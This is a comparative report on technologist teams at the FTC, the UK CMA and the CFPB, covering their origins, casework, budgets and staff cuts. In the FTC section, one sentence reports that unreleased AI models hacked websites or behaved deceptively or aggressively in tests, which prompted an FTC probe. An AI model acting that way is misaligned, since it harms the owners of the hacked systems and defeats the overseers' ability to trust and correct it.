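# The FTC Office of Technology compared with technology units at other regulators

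## The FTC Office of Technology: a central team serving the whole agency

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US competition and consumer protection law across most of the economy. Congress created it in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition, and in 1938 gave it power over "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". It now has duties under more than 80 laws, including those on telemarketing, credit reporting and children's online privacy, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. Although the FTC is not a dedicated AI regulator, it can act against AI companies, mostly under the broad 1938 wording. A firm that makes false claims about a chatbot can break the same law as a seller of fake cures.

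The FTC has two enforcement bureaus, one for consumer protection and one for competition, which investigate companies and take them to court. A third bureau supplies economists. Most of the agency's staff are lawyers. In February 2023 the FTC added the Office of Technology, a central team of engineers, data scientists and designers. The office lends its staff to cases in both enforcement bureaus. Enforcers elsewhere had already built such teams, and the FTC cited the data unit of the UK Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) as a precedent. Members of these teams are usually called technologists, meaning people a regulator hires for their technical skill to work on investigations and policy. A separate information office manages the FTC's own computers.

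### Why a regulator might want its own technologists

The FTC needed technical help long before software existed. *A Century of Technological Evolution at the Federal Trade Commission*, the post that announced the Office of Technology, describes the early radio era, when one company advertised a heating pad whose magnetic field would supposedly cure rheumatism. FTC staff asked advertisers for samples and formulas, and consulted the Food and Drug Administration and the Public Health Service on the science.

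The modern way to borrow expertise is to hire expert witnesses, who are expensive. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Congressional Budget Justification* (2023), the FTC asked for an extra $15 million for experts in competition cases alone. It said that defendants commonly outspend it, which forces its experts into longer and costlier rebuttals. The agency's inspector general first listed expert costs as a management challenge in 2018, and they remained on the list eight years later. Gould (2026), in *FY 2025 Report on the FTC's Top Management and Performance Challenges*, reported that case teams must now justify hiring an outsider, and that the Bureau of Competition used in-house experts in 18 cases between 2022 and 2025. Most of those experts were probably economists, who fill most such roles. The figure is therefore better evidence for in-house expertise in general than for hiring engineers.

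In 2023, the FTC's main argument was volume rather than cost. It said so many matters now involved data or code that "we can't rely solely on a case-by-case approach to engaging experts". Timing matters too, because a hired expert often analyses evidence that lawyers have already collected, and a lawyer who does not know that a company logs its software's errors will not request the logs. In PopSci's *The FTC is trying to get more tech-savvy*, Tejas Narechania, faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology, argued that a regulator without its own experts depends for information on the companies it is supposed to scrutinise.

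These arguments have limits, because a small permanent staff cannot cover every specialty from advertising auctions to chip design. The FTC never proposed to give up outside experts, and the office helps to find them. Recruitment may be the harder problem. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification*, the FTC said that the law does not let it pay on the same scale as some other regulators, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the Securities and Exchange Commission. An engineer who wants to work in enforcement can therefore earn more elsewhere in government, and the FTC must also compete with technology companies.

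### From a single adviser to an office

The office grew out of a single post, that of chief technologist. The agency hired its first chief technologist under President Obama to advise on policy questions raised by new technology, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2020) shows the post beneath the chairman's name, marked vacant.

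Other technologists were embedded in the bureaus, meaning that they belonged to an enforcement team and answered to its head. On the consumer protection side, they worked in the Division of Privacy and Identity Protection and an Office of Technology Research and Investigation, while the Bureau of Competition had them in its Technology Enforcement Division. The FTC said these technologists had already shown what technical staff could add to casework.

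Stephanie Nguyen became acting chief technology officer in October 2021. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, later made the appointment permanent, as PYMNTS reported in *FTC Chair Khan Appoints New Chief Technology Officer & Public Affairs Director*. The agency announced the Office of Technology, with Nguyen as its head, on 17 February 2023 (National Law Review). The commissioners voted 4–0 to approve the office.

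The office received three functions. It supports investigations and lawsuits, it advises the agency on policy and research, and it keeps in touch with outside researchers and the public about new technology. Casework had first claim on its time. In the FTC's budget request of March 2023, a month after the launch, the agency set out what that work involves:

- Technologists develop investigative techniques and help to draft civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena with which the FTC obtains documents and data.
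- They go through what the company hands over.
- They help the lawyers form a theory of what the company did wrong.
- They help to design the remedy, meaning what the company must do, or stop doing, after the case.
- Where a case goes to litigation, they serve as expert witnesses or help to find outside ones.

The office's policy work includes technical advice on bills in Congress and on 6(b) studies, in which the FTC orders companies to answer questions outside any enforcement case.

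The office brings no cases. The FTC groups it with support offices such as the Office of the General Counsel and the Office of Policy Planning, so the bureaus keep control of their cases and the office supplies them with staff. At the launch, the FTC said the new team would continue to work with the technologists embedded in the bureaus and that it hoped to unite their efforts.

The office's first job advertisements covered security, software engineering, data science, machine learning and interface design. By January 2025 the FTC also counted privacy engineers, user experience researchers and investigative journalists among the team.

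The size of the office is hard to establish. Nguyen told PopSci in 2023 that about 12 hires would roughly double the number of in-house technologists. That implies about two dozen once hiring was complete, or 2 percent of the FTC's staff at the time. The FTC does not appear to have published a headcount for the office. When it asked Congress for 310 more positions in March 2023, it itemised them by bureau and office and listed none for the Office of Technology, although both enforcement bureaus were to use some of theirs to understand technology better. Congress did not fund the expansion. The staffing tables in the FTC's budget request for fiscal 2026 have no line for the office either. Its staff are presumably among the 294 positions listed for 2025 under the broad heading "support".

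### What technologists did in cases

The FTC's *Technology is at an Inflection Point* (January 2025) is the longest official list of results. It covers 43 months, starting in June 2021. About 20 of those months fall before the office opened, and the FTC credits the results to the agency as a whole, so the office's own share must mostly be inferred.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, had wrongly accused people, including children, of shoplifting based on its facial recognition technology, and that most of the people accused were people of color. In December 2023 the agency announced a ban on Rite Aid's use of the technology. The FTC also lists Rite Aid among the companies that had to delete data they had improperly obtained or kept.

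A matter like this raises a technical question at every stage. The lawyers need records showing which images the system searched, how close a resemblance counted as a match, and what store employees did after an alert. Somebody then has to work out from those records how often the system was wrong, and about whom. The remedy also raises a technical question, because a company that deletes photographs but keeps software it built from them keeps much of the benefit of the original conduct. The FTC has therefore in some cases required companies to delete models or algorithms as well as data, and it names Amazon's Alexa, the doorbell camera company Ring and the education platform Edmodo as examples.

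All of these tasks match those the FTC assigned to the Office of Technology. But the agency's summary of the Rite Aid case does not name the staff who did them, and the office was only ten months old at the time of the ban. It is reasonable to suppose that technologists took part, but calling Rite Aid the office's case would go too far.

The link between technologists and remedies is firmer in data security. In December 2022, members of Nguyen's team presented an approach to security at a public Commission meeting. They proposed requiring measures that remove whole classes of risk, instead of telling companies in general terms to be careful. When the office launched two months later, the FTC described its technologists as helping to put such measures into orders. The measures included phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, and a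 data deletion schedule that the company must publish and follow. The agency cited its orders against Chegg, an education company, and Drizly, an alcohol delivery firm whose security failures had exposed the data of 2.5 million consumers. Both orders date from January 2023, so the best-documented contribution of FTC technologists to a remedy came from staff who were at the agency shortly before the Office of Technology existed.

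The office's founders also expected it to test companies' claims about AI products. The FTC later pursued such claims in Operation AI Comply, an enforcement sweep announced in September 2024. Its list of targets includes DoNotPay and the security screening company Evolv. Here again, the FTC has published the allegations and outcomes but little about who did the technical analysis.

The 6(b) study of AI partnerships tests the second function, research. The FTC opened the inquiry in January 2024 to examine investments and partnerships around generative AI and their possible effects on competition. The FTC's power to compel answers matters because the terms of such deals are largely private. The staff report set out key terms of the partnerships and named areas to watch. Because this was a study, it made no finding that anyone had broken the law and imposed no remedy. The Office of Technology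 also shares credit for the study, since the FTC gives the Office of Policy Planning the primary role in 6(b) work, with technologists as advisers.

A second study, on surveillance pricing, followed the same pattern. In July 2024 the FTC sent orders to eight companies about tools that use personal data to set individual prices. In January 2025 it published early findings, which it called a working prototype. The timing suggests the FTC hurried somewhat to publish before the change of administration, though its stated reason was how fast the technology was moving.

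The office can claim its publications without dispute. In May and December 2024, it issued lists of questions it wanted outside researchers to study, covering subjects such as AI-enabled fraud, algorithmic pricing and AI procurement. It also produced a staff report on technical capacity in 2024 and took part in an international forum for competition agencies.

### Leadership, money and staff since January 2025

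The office has had three heads since the start of 2025. Jake Denton, a 2021 university graduate and former technology policy researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, replaced Nguyen in February 2025, soon after Andrew Ferguson became FTC chairman. Ian Mason, the most recent head on record, was in charge in an acting capacity by 5 December 2025, the date on the FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025). An undated FTC leadership list still has him as acting chief technology officer. The list must be later than the chart, because it gives permanent directors for two offices that had acting heads in December.

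The FTC as a whole has shrunk. Unless marked otherwise, the table's figures for 2023 to 2026 come from the FTC's own funding history. Staff numbers are full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one.

| Fiscal year | Funding ($ million) | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 430.0 | 1,217 |
| 2024 | 425.7 | 1,292 |
| 2025 | 425.7 | 1,225 |
| 2026 | 383.6 | 1,100 (FTC's request) |
| 2027 (FTC's request) | 426.7 | 1,183 |

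Annual averages understate how quickly people left. In written testimony to the House in May 2025, the FTC reported that its staff had fallen from about 1,315 to 1,221 since the start of the fiscal year, and that it was aiming for its lowest level in ten years. Gould put departures for all of fiscal 2025 at about 250, nearly double the usual number, after the agency had offered staff incentives to leave. The FTC had itself requested the 2026 cut of about 10 percent, but in April 2026 it asked Congress to restore the money for 2027.

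None of this shows how many technologists remain, and Gould did not break the departures down by profession. Between the change of administration and the end of September 2025, the FTC hired three attorneys, and the vacancies it then advertised were for attorneys, paralegals and statisticians. Over the same period it won a $14.6 million federal grant for a data analysis system, which it hopes will help contain the cost of outside experts. The agency thus kept investing in technical tools, but nothing in Gould's account suggests that it was replacing engineers.

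Officially, the office continues much as before. Its web page lists the same three functions, and the FTC's budget request of 3 April 2026 names it among the offices that support the bureaus. The *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), given to a Senate committee twelve days later, names four components that carry out the agency's work. It leaves out the Office of Technology, but it also leaves out the General Counsel's office, so the omission deserves little weight.

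The more telling question is whether the office has a part in the FTC's largest current AI matter, its investigation of Anthropic and OpenAI. The agency opened the investigation in the summer of 2026, and *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) made it public on 30 September. The investigation followed a series of incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. The FTC is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive conduct. On 14 October it sent both companies civil investigative demands. Each ran to more than 50 pages and sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic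 executives, as Curi reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

Drafting demands of this kind was among the first tasks the FTC gave its technologists in 2023, and lawyers probably needed technical help to write 50 useful pages about the behaviour of unreleased models. That help could have come from Mason's staff, from technologists in the Bureau of Consumer Protection or from outside. Curi's account of the subpoenas describes no role for the Office of Technology. The FTC confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News but declined to comment further on the probe (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

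## The UK Competition and Markets Authority's data and technology unit

The CMA does much the same job in the UK as the FTC in the United States. It reviews mergers, acts against cartels and abuses of market power, and enforces consumer protection law. It can also study a whole market, such as online advertising, without accusing any firm of breaking the law. Its technology unit is four years older than the FTC's office, and its founder has published a much fuller account of what the staff do in cases.

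### From announcement to almost 50 staff

In November 2017 the CMA announced a team to deal with companies' use of algorithms, artificial intelligence and big data. The Register's *It's 2017 and the UK's competition watchdog just got a data-tech team* (2017) reports that the CMA wanted to match the growing expertise of the companies it dealt with. Andrea Coscelli, then chief executive, said the agency was doing much more digital work than five years earlier, in both consumer and competition cases.

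The CMA chose Stefan Hunt, who had led data work at the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, to build the team. The Data, Technology and Analytics (DaTA) unit launched in February 2019. By that May the CMA had recruited 15 data scientists in six months, and by October the unit had 20 data scientists and engineers, according to the CMA's *Tech insights and agile working in the DaTA Unit* (2019). It had almost 50 people by June 2022, according to Hunt's *The technology-led transformation of competition and consumer agencies* (2022). Hunt's paper is the main source on how the unit works, but its judgements of success need some caution because it gives Hunt's personal views and Hunt was still running the unit at the time.

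### Five kinds of work

Hunt divides the unit's work into five roles: expert advice to case teams, data acquisition and data science, software tools, behavioural science, and research. The research includes horizon scanning, a systematic search for technologies that may cause problems later.

Hunt ranks expert advice first for return per person, because one or two specialists can speed up a whole case team or change what it looks for, whereas large data analyses need far more staff time. When the CMA investigated Meta's use of advertising data, the unit first assigned technology advisers, but the case soon proved to depend on how Meta's algorithms worked. A data scientist with experience inside technology firms then joined and, in Hunt's view, opened important lines of inquiry that the team would otherwise have missed. Technologists also draft the CMA's technical questions to companies and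 attend meetings, where they have sometimes recognised on the spot that a company's technical account was misleading.

Hunt offers no measurements to support the ranking. Hunt also accepts that a lawyer or economist could learn to understand the same technology, so the gain is in speed and thoroughness.

The CMA's best example of data science is its study of digital advertising, which began in July 2019 and ran for a year. The study team obtained about 4 terabytes of data from Google and Microsoft's Bing, covering searches, the effect of ad targeting and the fees Google charged. One analysis used every UK search on both engines over one week. Search terms can contain private details such as home addresses, so the CMA received them in hashed form. Hashing turns text into a code, and the same text always gives the same code, so staff could see when both engines had received the same search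 without being able to read it.

Bing had received fewer than 1 in 100 of the rarest 30 percent of Google's searches, while Google had received more than 30 percent of Bing's rare searches. Hunt summarises this as a thirtyfold advantage in data on rare searches, which can help Google give better results for them. The finding led the study team to consider making Google share search and click data with rivals.

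A second analysis used a Google experiment that disabled third-party cookies, the small files that let advertisers track people across sites. Publishers' advertising revenue fell by an estimated 70 percent. This estimate became important when Google proposed removing those cookies. Elsewhere in the paper, Hunt describes the result as a 70 percent increase in price from targeting, which would be a much smaller effect, but the detailed account supports the fall in revenue.

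The unit also gathers data without relying on companies to provide it. Early in the pandemic, the CMA opened an online complaints form, which received more than 15,000 complaints in its busiest week. The unit's software identified the company and problem in each complaint, and the results led to several consumer enforcement cases. The unit also wrote code to check whether payday lenders' websites linked to a price comparison site, as a CMA remedy required. The CMA then wrote to the lenders whose websites did not have the link.

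The unit differs most from the FTC's Office of Technology in building software tools, which is not among the Office's three stated functions. The CMA writes its own software when no cost-effective commercial product exists. Its Evidence Submission Portal checks and processes the documents that companies send in merger cases, and has cut the wait before staff can read them from four days to one. The CMA took in more than seven million documents for Nvidia's proposed purchase of the chip designer Arm, while its earlier systems could handle only a few hundred thousand.

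The behavioural scientists, who joined in early 2020, study how the design of a website or app steers its users. The team grew from three people to six by 2022. In cases on antivirus and gaming subscriptions, they examined the emails, default settings and cancellation steps that affected whether customers let a contract renew, and they assessed the remedies companies offered. The FTC differs less here, since it has user experience researchers and Hunt counts it among the agencies with similar skills. The CMA unit also absorbed the agency's digital forensics specialists, who recover evidence from phones and computers. The FTC has not named forensics among its office's skills.

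The unit did research to prepare the CMA for future cases. In January 2021 it published a review of the ways algorithms can harm consumers and competition. Most earlier work had dealt with algorithms that collude on prices, and the unit thought other problems deserved more attention, such as a platform ranking its own products above its rivals'. A 2022 paper listed 21 design practices that agencies should watch for.

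Some of the unit's work concerns the oversight of AI. As early as May 2019 the CMA was recruiting a director to develop, among other things, its ability to audit algorithms, which means examining how automated systems behave and whether they cause harm. In 2022 it published two papers on algorithms with the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which are the FCA, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. One paper covered the benefits and harms of algorithms, and the other covered the existing market for audits, its future and the role regulators might play. By then the unit was already doing similar work in an investigation of fake reviews, for which its staff wrote substantial parts of the CMA's requests to Google and Amazon for details of the systems meant to catch such reviews.

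### How Hunt organised the unit

Hunt reported to the CMA's chief economist, which saved the cost of setting up a separate directorate. The arrangement also meant that the CMA's economists, roughly 100 of whom worked on cases, could help the DaTA unit's members, who numbered about 25, find cases that suited their skills. Economists and data scientists could also stand in for each other on some tasks.

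Hunt built each team in the unit around a single skill rather than mixing professions in teams devoted to a function, such as remedies. Specialists worked among their peers, and Hunt brought specialists from different teams together for particular projects. Most technologists thought of themselves as data scientists or engineers first and did not expect a career in competition policy, so Hunt hoped that working on their own discipline would persuade them to stay.

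Hunt had assumed that data scientists would want to join cases about Google's and Facebook's power, but most of them wanted to write code and analyse data. Much of the casework was qualitative and involved reading technical specifications, questioning a company's engineers and explaining their answers to lawyers. In October 2019 the CMA therefore began recruiting a technology insight team to do this work. Its members came from law, economics, technology policy and computing, and some had already worked at the CMA. The team usually looks at a case first, then decides whether it needs a data scientist or an engineer.

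Skill with software does not guarantee an interest in investigations, and the CMA had to recruit for that interest separately. This may be the most useful lesson in Hunt's paper for an agency that plans to hire engineers to investigate AI companies.

Hunt also tried to limit how often the unit embedded technologists in cases. At the CMA, an embedded technologist attends most of a case team's meetings but still belongs to the unit, whereas the FTC's embedded technologists belonged to the enforcement bureaus. Embedded technologists learn far more about the case but have less time for other cases and for technical work. Most digital cases therefore got only a little of the unit's time, and two or three got more.

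Recruitment was easier than Hunt had expected. The CMA could not compete with technology companies on pay, but many applicants, especially junior ones, liked the idea of working in the public interest on data that no other organisation could obtain. Hunt advertised many roles at once, so that more people who saw the campaign would find a suitable one, and used coding tests to choose between applicants.

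The unit had difficulty filling posts that required a combination of skills. Few people had deep technical knowledge, wanted to do qualitative work and could quickly learn competition law and economics. Managers who understood the technology were also scarce. An advertisement for a director of algorithm assessment and technology insight drew a very large response, but Hunt described the labour market for such people as thin.

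### Google's Privacy Sandbox

Of the antitrust cases Hunt describes, the unit committed the most staff to the CMA's investigation of Google's Privacy Sandbox, a plan to end Chrome's support for third-party cookies and replace them with new tools. The browser itself would work out users' interests from their browsing history and let advertisers target those interests. It would also tell advertisers how well their ads had worked, but only in combined, delayed and slightly randomised reports that hid what any one person had done.

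The plan promised more privacy, but Google also sells advertising, and its rivals depended on the cookies it meant to remove. The CMA opened its case in January 2021, before Google had made the change. The CMA (2025) later explained that it was originally concerned that Google might keep its own ability to track users while taking it away from others. Google might also use its control of the new tools to favour its own advertising business in ways that outsiders could not check, and Chrome users might have little choice over how Google used their data.

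By June 2022, three members of the DaTA unit were embedded in the case team. According to Hunt, technologists attended the key meetings with Google and others, and led the CMA's effort to understand the technology. Some of the questions had no purely legal or economic answer. For example, Google wanted to hide some information about users' devices because companies could use it to track people without cookies, but websites also used some of it to prevent fraud. The technologists also worked with economists on a testing programme, to make sure it would show how the new tools affected the market.

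In February 2022 the CMA accepted legally binding commitments from Google to consult other companies, involve the CMA and the Information Commissioner's Office in the design of the Privacy Sandbox, and not discriminate against advertising rivals. Google also agreed to pause before removing third-party cookies so that the CMA could decide whether to reopen the case, and to limit its advertising business's use of personal data once the cookies were gone. The CMA published quarterly reports on Google's compliance, according to AdExchanger's *The CMA Wants To Wash Its Hands Of The Privacy Sandbox*.

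Google never removed the cookies. In July 2024 it said it would ask Chrome users to choose whether to keep them, and in April 2025 it dropped that idea too. It then asked the CMA to end the commitments. All 15 respondents to the CMA's consultation objected, partly because they feared that Google might change its mind again. The CMA answered that its concerns had depended on the removal of the cookies and that it had no evidence that Google still planned to remove them. It released Google from the commitments on 17 October 2025, three years and eight months after accepting them. Google announced the same day that it was retiring several of the tools.

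This makes the case hard to judge. When it opened the consultation, the CMA said it believed its oversight had stopped Google from designing the tools to favour Google's own advertising services (CMA, 2025). However, the tools never replaced cookies, so that design was never tested in the market. There is also no evidence that the CMA's technologists caused Google to give up.

Results from the testing the unit worked on were published in June 2025 and indicated that publishers would earn materially less with the new tools than with cookies. The CMA relied on this when it concluded that the tools were unlikely to matter much to competition while cookies remained, and that it could safely end its supervision. Without its own evidence on how the tools performed, the CMA would have had to rely more on evidence from Google and the companies that opposed it.

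No independent body appears to have evaluated the unit, and outside views of the case do not settle how good it is. Movement for an Open Web, the advocacy group whose complaint prompted the investigation, called the outcome a victory and credited its own campaign, according to MediaPost's *Google 'Released' From CMA Privacy Sandbox Commitments*. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, has called the arrival of technologists one of the top five developments in competition policy in three decades. But he was talking about agencies in general, and had until recently been a non-executive director of the CMA.

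Hunt thought the unit's staff were stretched too thin to have much influence on how case teams planned their analysis. Hunt also thought the developers should have set themselves more demanding goals and shown colleagues rough versions of their software much earlier.

### A larger directorate in a smaller agency

The unit has since moved up the CMA's hierarchy. Karen Croxson, previously the FCA's deputy chief economist, became Chief Data, Technology and Insight Officer on 2 April 2024. The post includes a seat on the senior executive team, according to the CMA's official biography, *Dr Karen Croxson*. Hunt had reported to the chief economist, but the CMA now lists Croxson alongside the chief economic adviser.

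By April 2025 the CMA had created an Executive Directorate for Data, Technology and Insight. It includes business strategy and financial analysts as well as the data scientists, technology specialists, behavioural scientists and forensic staff, according to the CMA's *Driving business and investor insight across our work* (2025). It also runs the CMA's internal technology systems, most of which were outside Hunt's unit. The FTC still keeps its technologists separate from the staff who run its internal systems.

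The directorate's AI Centre of Excellence develops expertise for both the CMA's own use of AI and its approach to regulation. The CMA has produced considerable work on AI recently, but mostly credits it to the agency as a whole rather than to the directorate. The CMA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) lists guidance on how consumer law applies to businesses that use AI agents, an analysis of what such agents could mean for consumers, and advice on avoiding collusion through pricing algorithms. The agency has also built AI agents to look for consumer harm on a large scale, and it uses data analysis to detect bid-rigging in public procurement.

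The CMA's formal casework also involves AI. In May 2026 it began investigating Microsoft's business software under a new law that lets it set rules for the most powerful technology firms. It is examining, among other issues, how well rival AI products can connect with Microsoft's programs. It has also introduced requirements meant to give publishers more control over how Google uses their content in AI-generated answers. The annual report does not identify which staff did the technical work in either matter.

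The CMA, like the FTC, has shrunk. Its workforce fell from 1,145 to 988 in the year to November 2025, after the agency offered staff a voluntary exit scheme (Menon, 2026, *Workforce at UK CMA shrinks 14% amid exit program*). At the end of March 2026 the figure was 1,001. The agency's budget for 2026–27 is flat in cash terms, a cut after inflation.

The technology directorate's spending rose by 9 percent in 2025–26, from £18.3 million to £19.9 million, while the CMA's total spending fell by 6 percent. The CMA attributed the increase mainly to higher staffing costs as the directorate expanded, and linked the expansion to the modernisation of its own systems. The increase may therefore have supported internal technology more than investigations.

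The CMA does not appear to publish a headcount for the directorate. If the directorate pays nearly all of the CMA's £5.8 million information technology bill and its staff cost about £100,000 each, the average for the agency, it would have roughly 140 people. That number is not comparable with Hunt's 50, because it includes the people who run the CMA's computers and the newer business analysts.

The CMA has continued to recruit despite the exit scheme. In February 2026 it was advertising for a data engineer who could write production-quality code and build data pipelines, at a starting salary of £49,400 (*Data Engineer*).

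## Technologists at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and in state attorney general offices

The CFPB, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, polices mortgages, credit cards, payment apps and other financial products sold to the public. Like the FTC and the CMA, it hired engineers, data scientists and designers to work on cases, but it placed them in its enforcement and supervision teams rather than in a separate office. In February 2025 the bureau dismissed most or all of them, and a lawsuit over the rest of its staff is ongoing. Several states have started to hire technologists, mainly to enforce new privacy laws.

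### Supervision and enforcement

Enforcement at the CFPB resembles the FTC's casework, but supervision has no real counterpart at the FTC. CFPB examiners regularly inspect banks and other financial firms, even when no one suspects a violation, and press the firms to correct any problems they find. Brian Shearer, then the bureau's head of policy planning, gave examples in a sworn statement included in the National Treasury Employees Union's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for Leave to File Supplemental Declarations* (2025). He said examiners had stopped car lenders from mistakenly repossessing vehicles from borrowers who were not in default, and that supervision had returned $350 million over two years to people harmed by illegal fees.

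Supervision can involve technologists earlier than enforcement does. During a routine inspection, an examiner can ask a lender how its credit model works, whereas an enforcement team often learns of a faulty algorithm after it has harmed someone.

### Erie Meyer's hiring programme

Erie Meyer, the CFPB's chief technologist from October 2021, ran the programme. She began her career in the Ohio attorney general's office during the financial crisis, building tools to help protect consumers' rights, according to the Center for Law and the Economy's *Erie Meyer*. She joined the team that launched the CFPB in 2011 and co-founded the US Digital Service, a White House unit that modernised government services. At the FTC, she advised Commissioner Rohit Chopra and later became chief technologist under Lina Khan. She rejoined the CFPB after Chopra became its director.

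In February 2022 the CFPB began a pilot that put data scientists in supervision and enforcement teams. That July it opened the programme to designers, product managers and engineers. Meyer described the work in the CFPB's *Technologists wanted*. Designers would look for dark patterns, interfaces that trick people into choices they did not mean to make. Data specialists would help detect discrimination in lending, and software engineers would look for ageing bank systems whose failure could harm customers.

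The bureau wanted to hire about 25 people, according to Nextgov's *CFPB expands technologist hiring program*. Salaries ran from about $112,000 for a technologist to as much as $240,000 for a senior one. The CFPB could offer more than most federal agencies because it draws its money from the Federal Reserve and sets its own pay scale. Staff could work remotely from anywhere in the country, but the jobs lasted only two years, with a possible extension to four.

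The bureau turned more explicitly to AI in 2024. The CFPB's *Public Interest Tech Jobs* said companies were marketing AI as a solution to any problem, often without being able to explain how it worked. It invited technologists to apply once for jobs at several agencies, including the FTC, the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Applicants with suitable experience took a skills test, and each agency could then choose from those who passed. The bureau does not appear to have reported how many people the agencies hired this way.

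### Technologists inside the case teams

At the CFPB, senior technologists reported to the directors of enforcement and supervision, and the other technologists reported to the senior ones. The CFPB's *Hiring technologists to protect consumers* explains that the bureau chose these reporting lines to signal that technical expertise mattered to its regulation of the market. Meyer advised the bureau's director and led the whole programme, but she did not run a separate department that lent people to cases.

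The arrangement put technologists close to the evidence from the start of an examination, so they did not have to wait for a lawyer to notice a technical problem and ask another office for help. A senior technologist could also take a disagreement straight to the head of the division.

But a central unit can more easily move an expert from one division to another when priorities change. It also gives technologists colleagues who understand their work, while an embedded engineer may be the only one on a team of lawyers. The bureau tried to reduce this isolation by treating its technologists as a cohort. They met Meyer regularly to discuss unfinished work, and the designers among them compared notes with those who built the CFPB's website. The bureau had about 25 posts across two large divisions, though, so most case teams can have had little or no technical help.

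*Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra and Chief Technologist Erie Meyer* cites a published analysis of the use of advanced technology, including generative AI, in customer service. The analysis was research and did not accuse any particular bank of breaking the law. Meyer later told Context, the Thomson Reuters Foundation's news site, that her team had worked on the spread of chatbots in consumer finance. She described the danger that an older customer asks for help and "gets stuck in a doom loop with a robot". A technologist can work out what such a system recognises, when it hands a customer to a person, and what happens to a problem that fits none of its categories.

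The technologists' role in enforcement is harder to see, as it is at the FTC. Context notes that, after the hiring began in 2022, the CFPB issued multi-million-dollar orders against the money transfer company Wise, against Block, which runs Cash App, and against Apple and Goldman Sachs over the Apple credit card. It does not report that technologists worked on any of these cases. At the time of the dismissals, the technologists were investigating whether consumers received clear information about how AI tools made decisions on matters such as mortgages.

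### The dismissals of February 2025

Meyer resigned on 7 February 2025, shortly after the change of administration. The following week the CFPB laid off about 73 recent recruits and then, on 13 February, dismissed between 70 and 100 fixed-term employees, according to NPR (2025). Context reported that up to 20 of those dismissed were technologists. The technologists could not make an exact count because the bureau had locked them out of their work accounts, but Meyer said that it had fired all or very nearly all of them.

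The bureau dismissed its technologists because they were term employees, not because of their skills. American Banker's *Trump officials fire dozens of Chopra's hires at CFPB* reports that the dismissal email went to every term employee, including financial analysts and special advisers. An employee who attended planning meetings and testified under the name Alex Doe said that term and probationary staff would go first, then about 1,200 others, and then most of those who remained. The technologists' short contracts therefore exposed them more than their place in the organisation did, and the bureau could have dismissed a central office of term employees just as easily.

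The employees' union had already sued. On 14 February Judge Amy Berman Jackson temporarily barred the CFPB from deleting data and from dismissing anyone except for individual misconduct or poor performance, according to the docket on PacerMonitor (2025). The Hill's *Judge blocks Trump administration from dismantling CFPB* reports that a broader injunction in March ordered the bureau to reinstate the workers it had dismissed. Those workers presumably included the technologists.

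An appeals court narrowed the injunction in April and required the bureau to assess staff individually before firing them. Within a week, 1,483 employees received layoff notices, and Jackson blocked those layoffs too, Courthouse News reported. In August 2025 a divided appeals panel sided with the administration (Michigan Public's *CFPB staff layoffs can proceed, appeals court rules* (2025)). Until then the injunction had kept the affected staff in their jobs, but they had less to do because the bureau had dropped a number of its cases.

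The full appeals court then took up the case. In June 2026 it refused to let the administration immediately carry out a revised plan and sent the case back to Jackson, according to Reuters' *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans* (2026). The plan would remove about half of the remaining staff. Enforcement and supervision, the two divisions that had employed the technologists, face some of the largest cuts (Bloomberg Government's *Vought’s Latest CFPB Plan Sent to Judge Who Halted Mass Firings* (2026)).

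### Meyer's evidence about the bureau's data

Meyer gave the court at least three sworn statements. On 14 February, in *Second Declaration of Erie Meyer* (2025), she warned that the bureau might soon delete twelve years of records, including examination files, consumer complaints and personal information. She based this on press coverage and reports from people inside the bureau. Jackson issued the order against deleting data the same day.

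In her third statement, filed with the union's motion on 27 February, she explains how the bureau could lose data without anyone ordering its deletion. Outside contractors held much of it, and they normally have to delete the government's data when a contract ends. Cancelling contracts in bulk can therefore destroy records within days or weeks unless the termination notices require contractors to keep them. A contracting officer who testified as Charlie Doe knew of no notice that did so. Doe said the bureau had sent termination notices for more than 100 contracts in four days, including all its contracts with outside experts, even those working on pending lawsuits. The CFPB was thus cutting off the usual substitute for its own technologists in the same week that it dismissed them.

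Meyer also listed 32 cybersecurity contracts that the administration's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, reported cancelling. The contracts covered virus scanning, secure file transfer and the analysis of audit logs, which record who has opened or changed a file. Meyer said that without that analysis, the bureau might never learn that someone had broken into its systems. The CFPB's chief operating officer, Adam Martinez, had told the court that security monitoring was continuing.

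Meyer had left before the cancellations and knew about them only second-hand, but Doe had handled such contracts personally. Meyer did not claim to know of any database the bureau had already erased. The March injunction forbade the destruction of records and reversed the wholesale cancellation of contracts.

The same statement shows how a technologist can document harm that a lawyer might miss. On 7 February the CFPB's homepage began showing an error message. Meyer said her colleagues had marked up the site's advice so that search engines would show it at the top of their results. After the homepage failed, she said, the advice lost those positions, in some cases to scam sites. In April she also gave evidence in a separate lawsuit against the Social Security Administration, in the *Supplemental Declaration of Erie Meyer* (2025).

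### How many technologists remain

The CFPB does not appear to have published a count of its remaining technologists, and there is none in the court filings or news coverage. The whole bureau had roughly 1,100 employees in July 2026, down from about 1,750 at the end of the Biden administration, according to Banking Dive.

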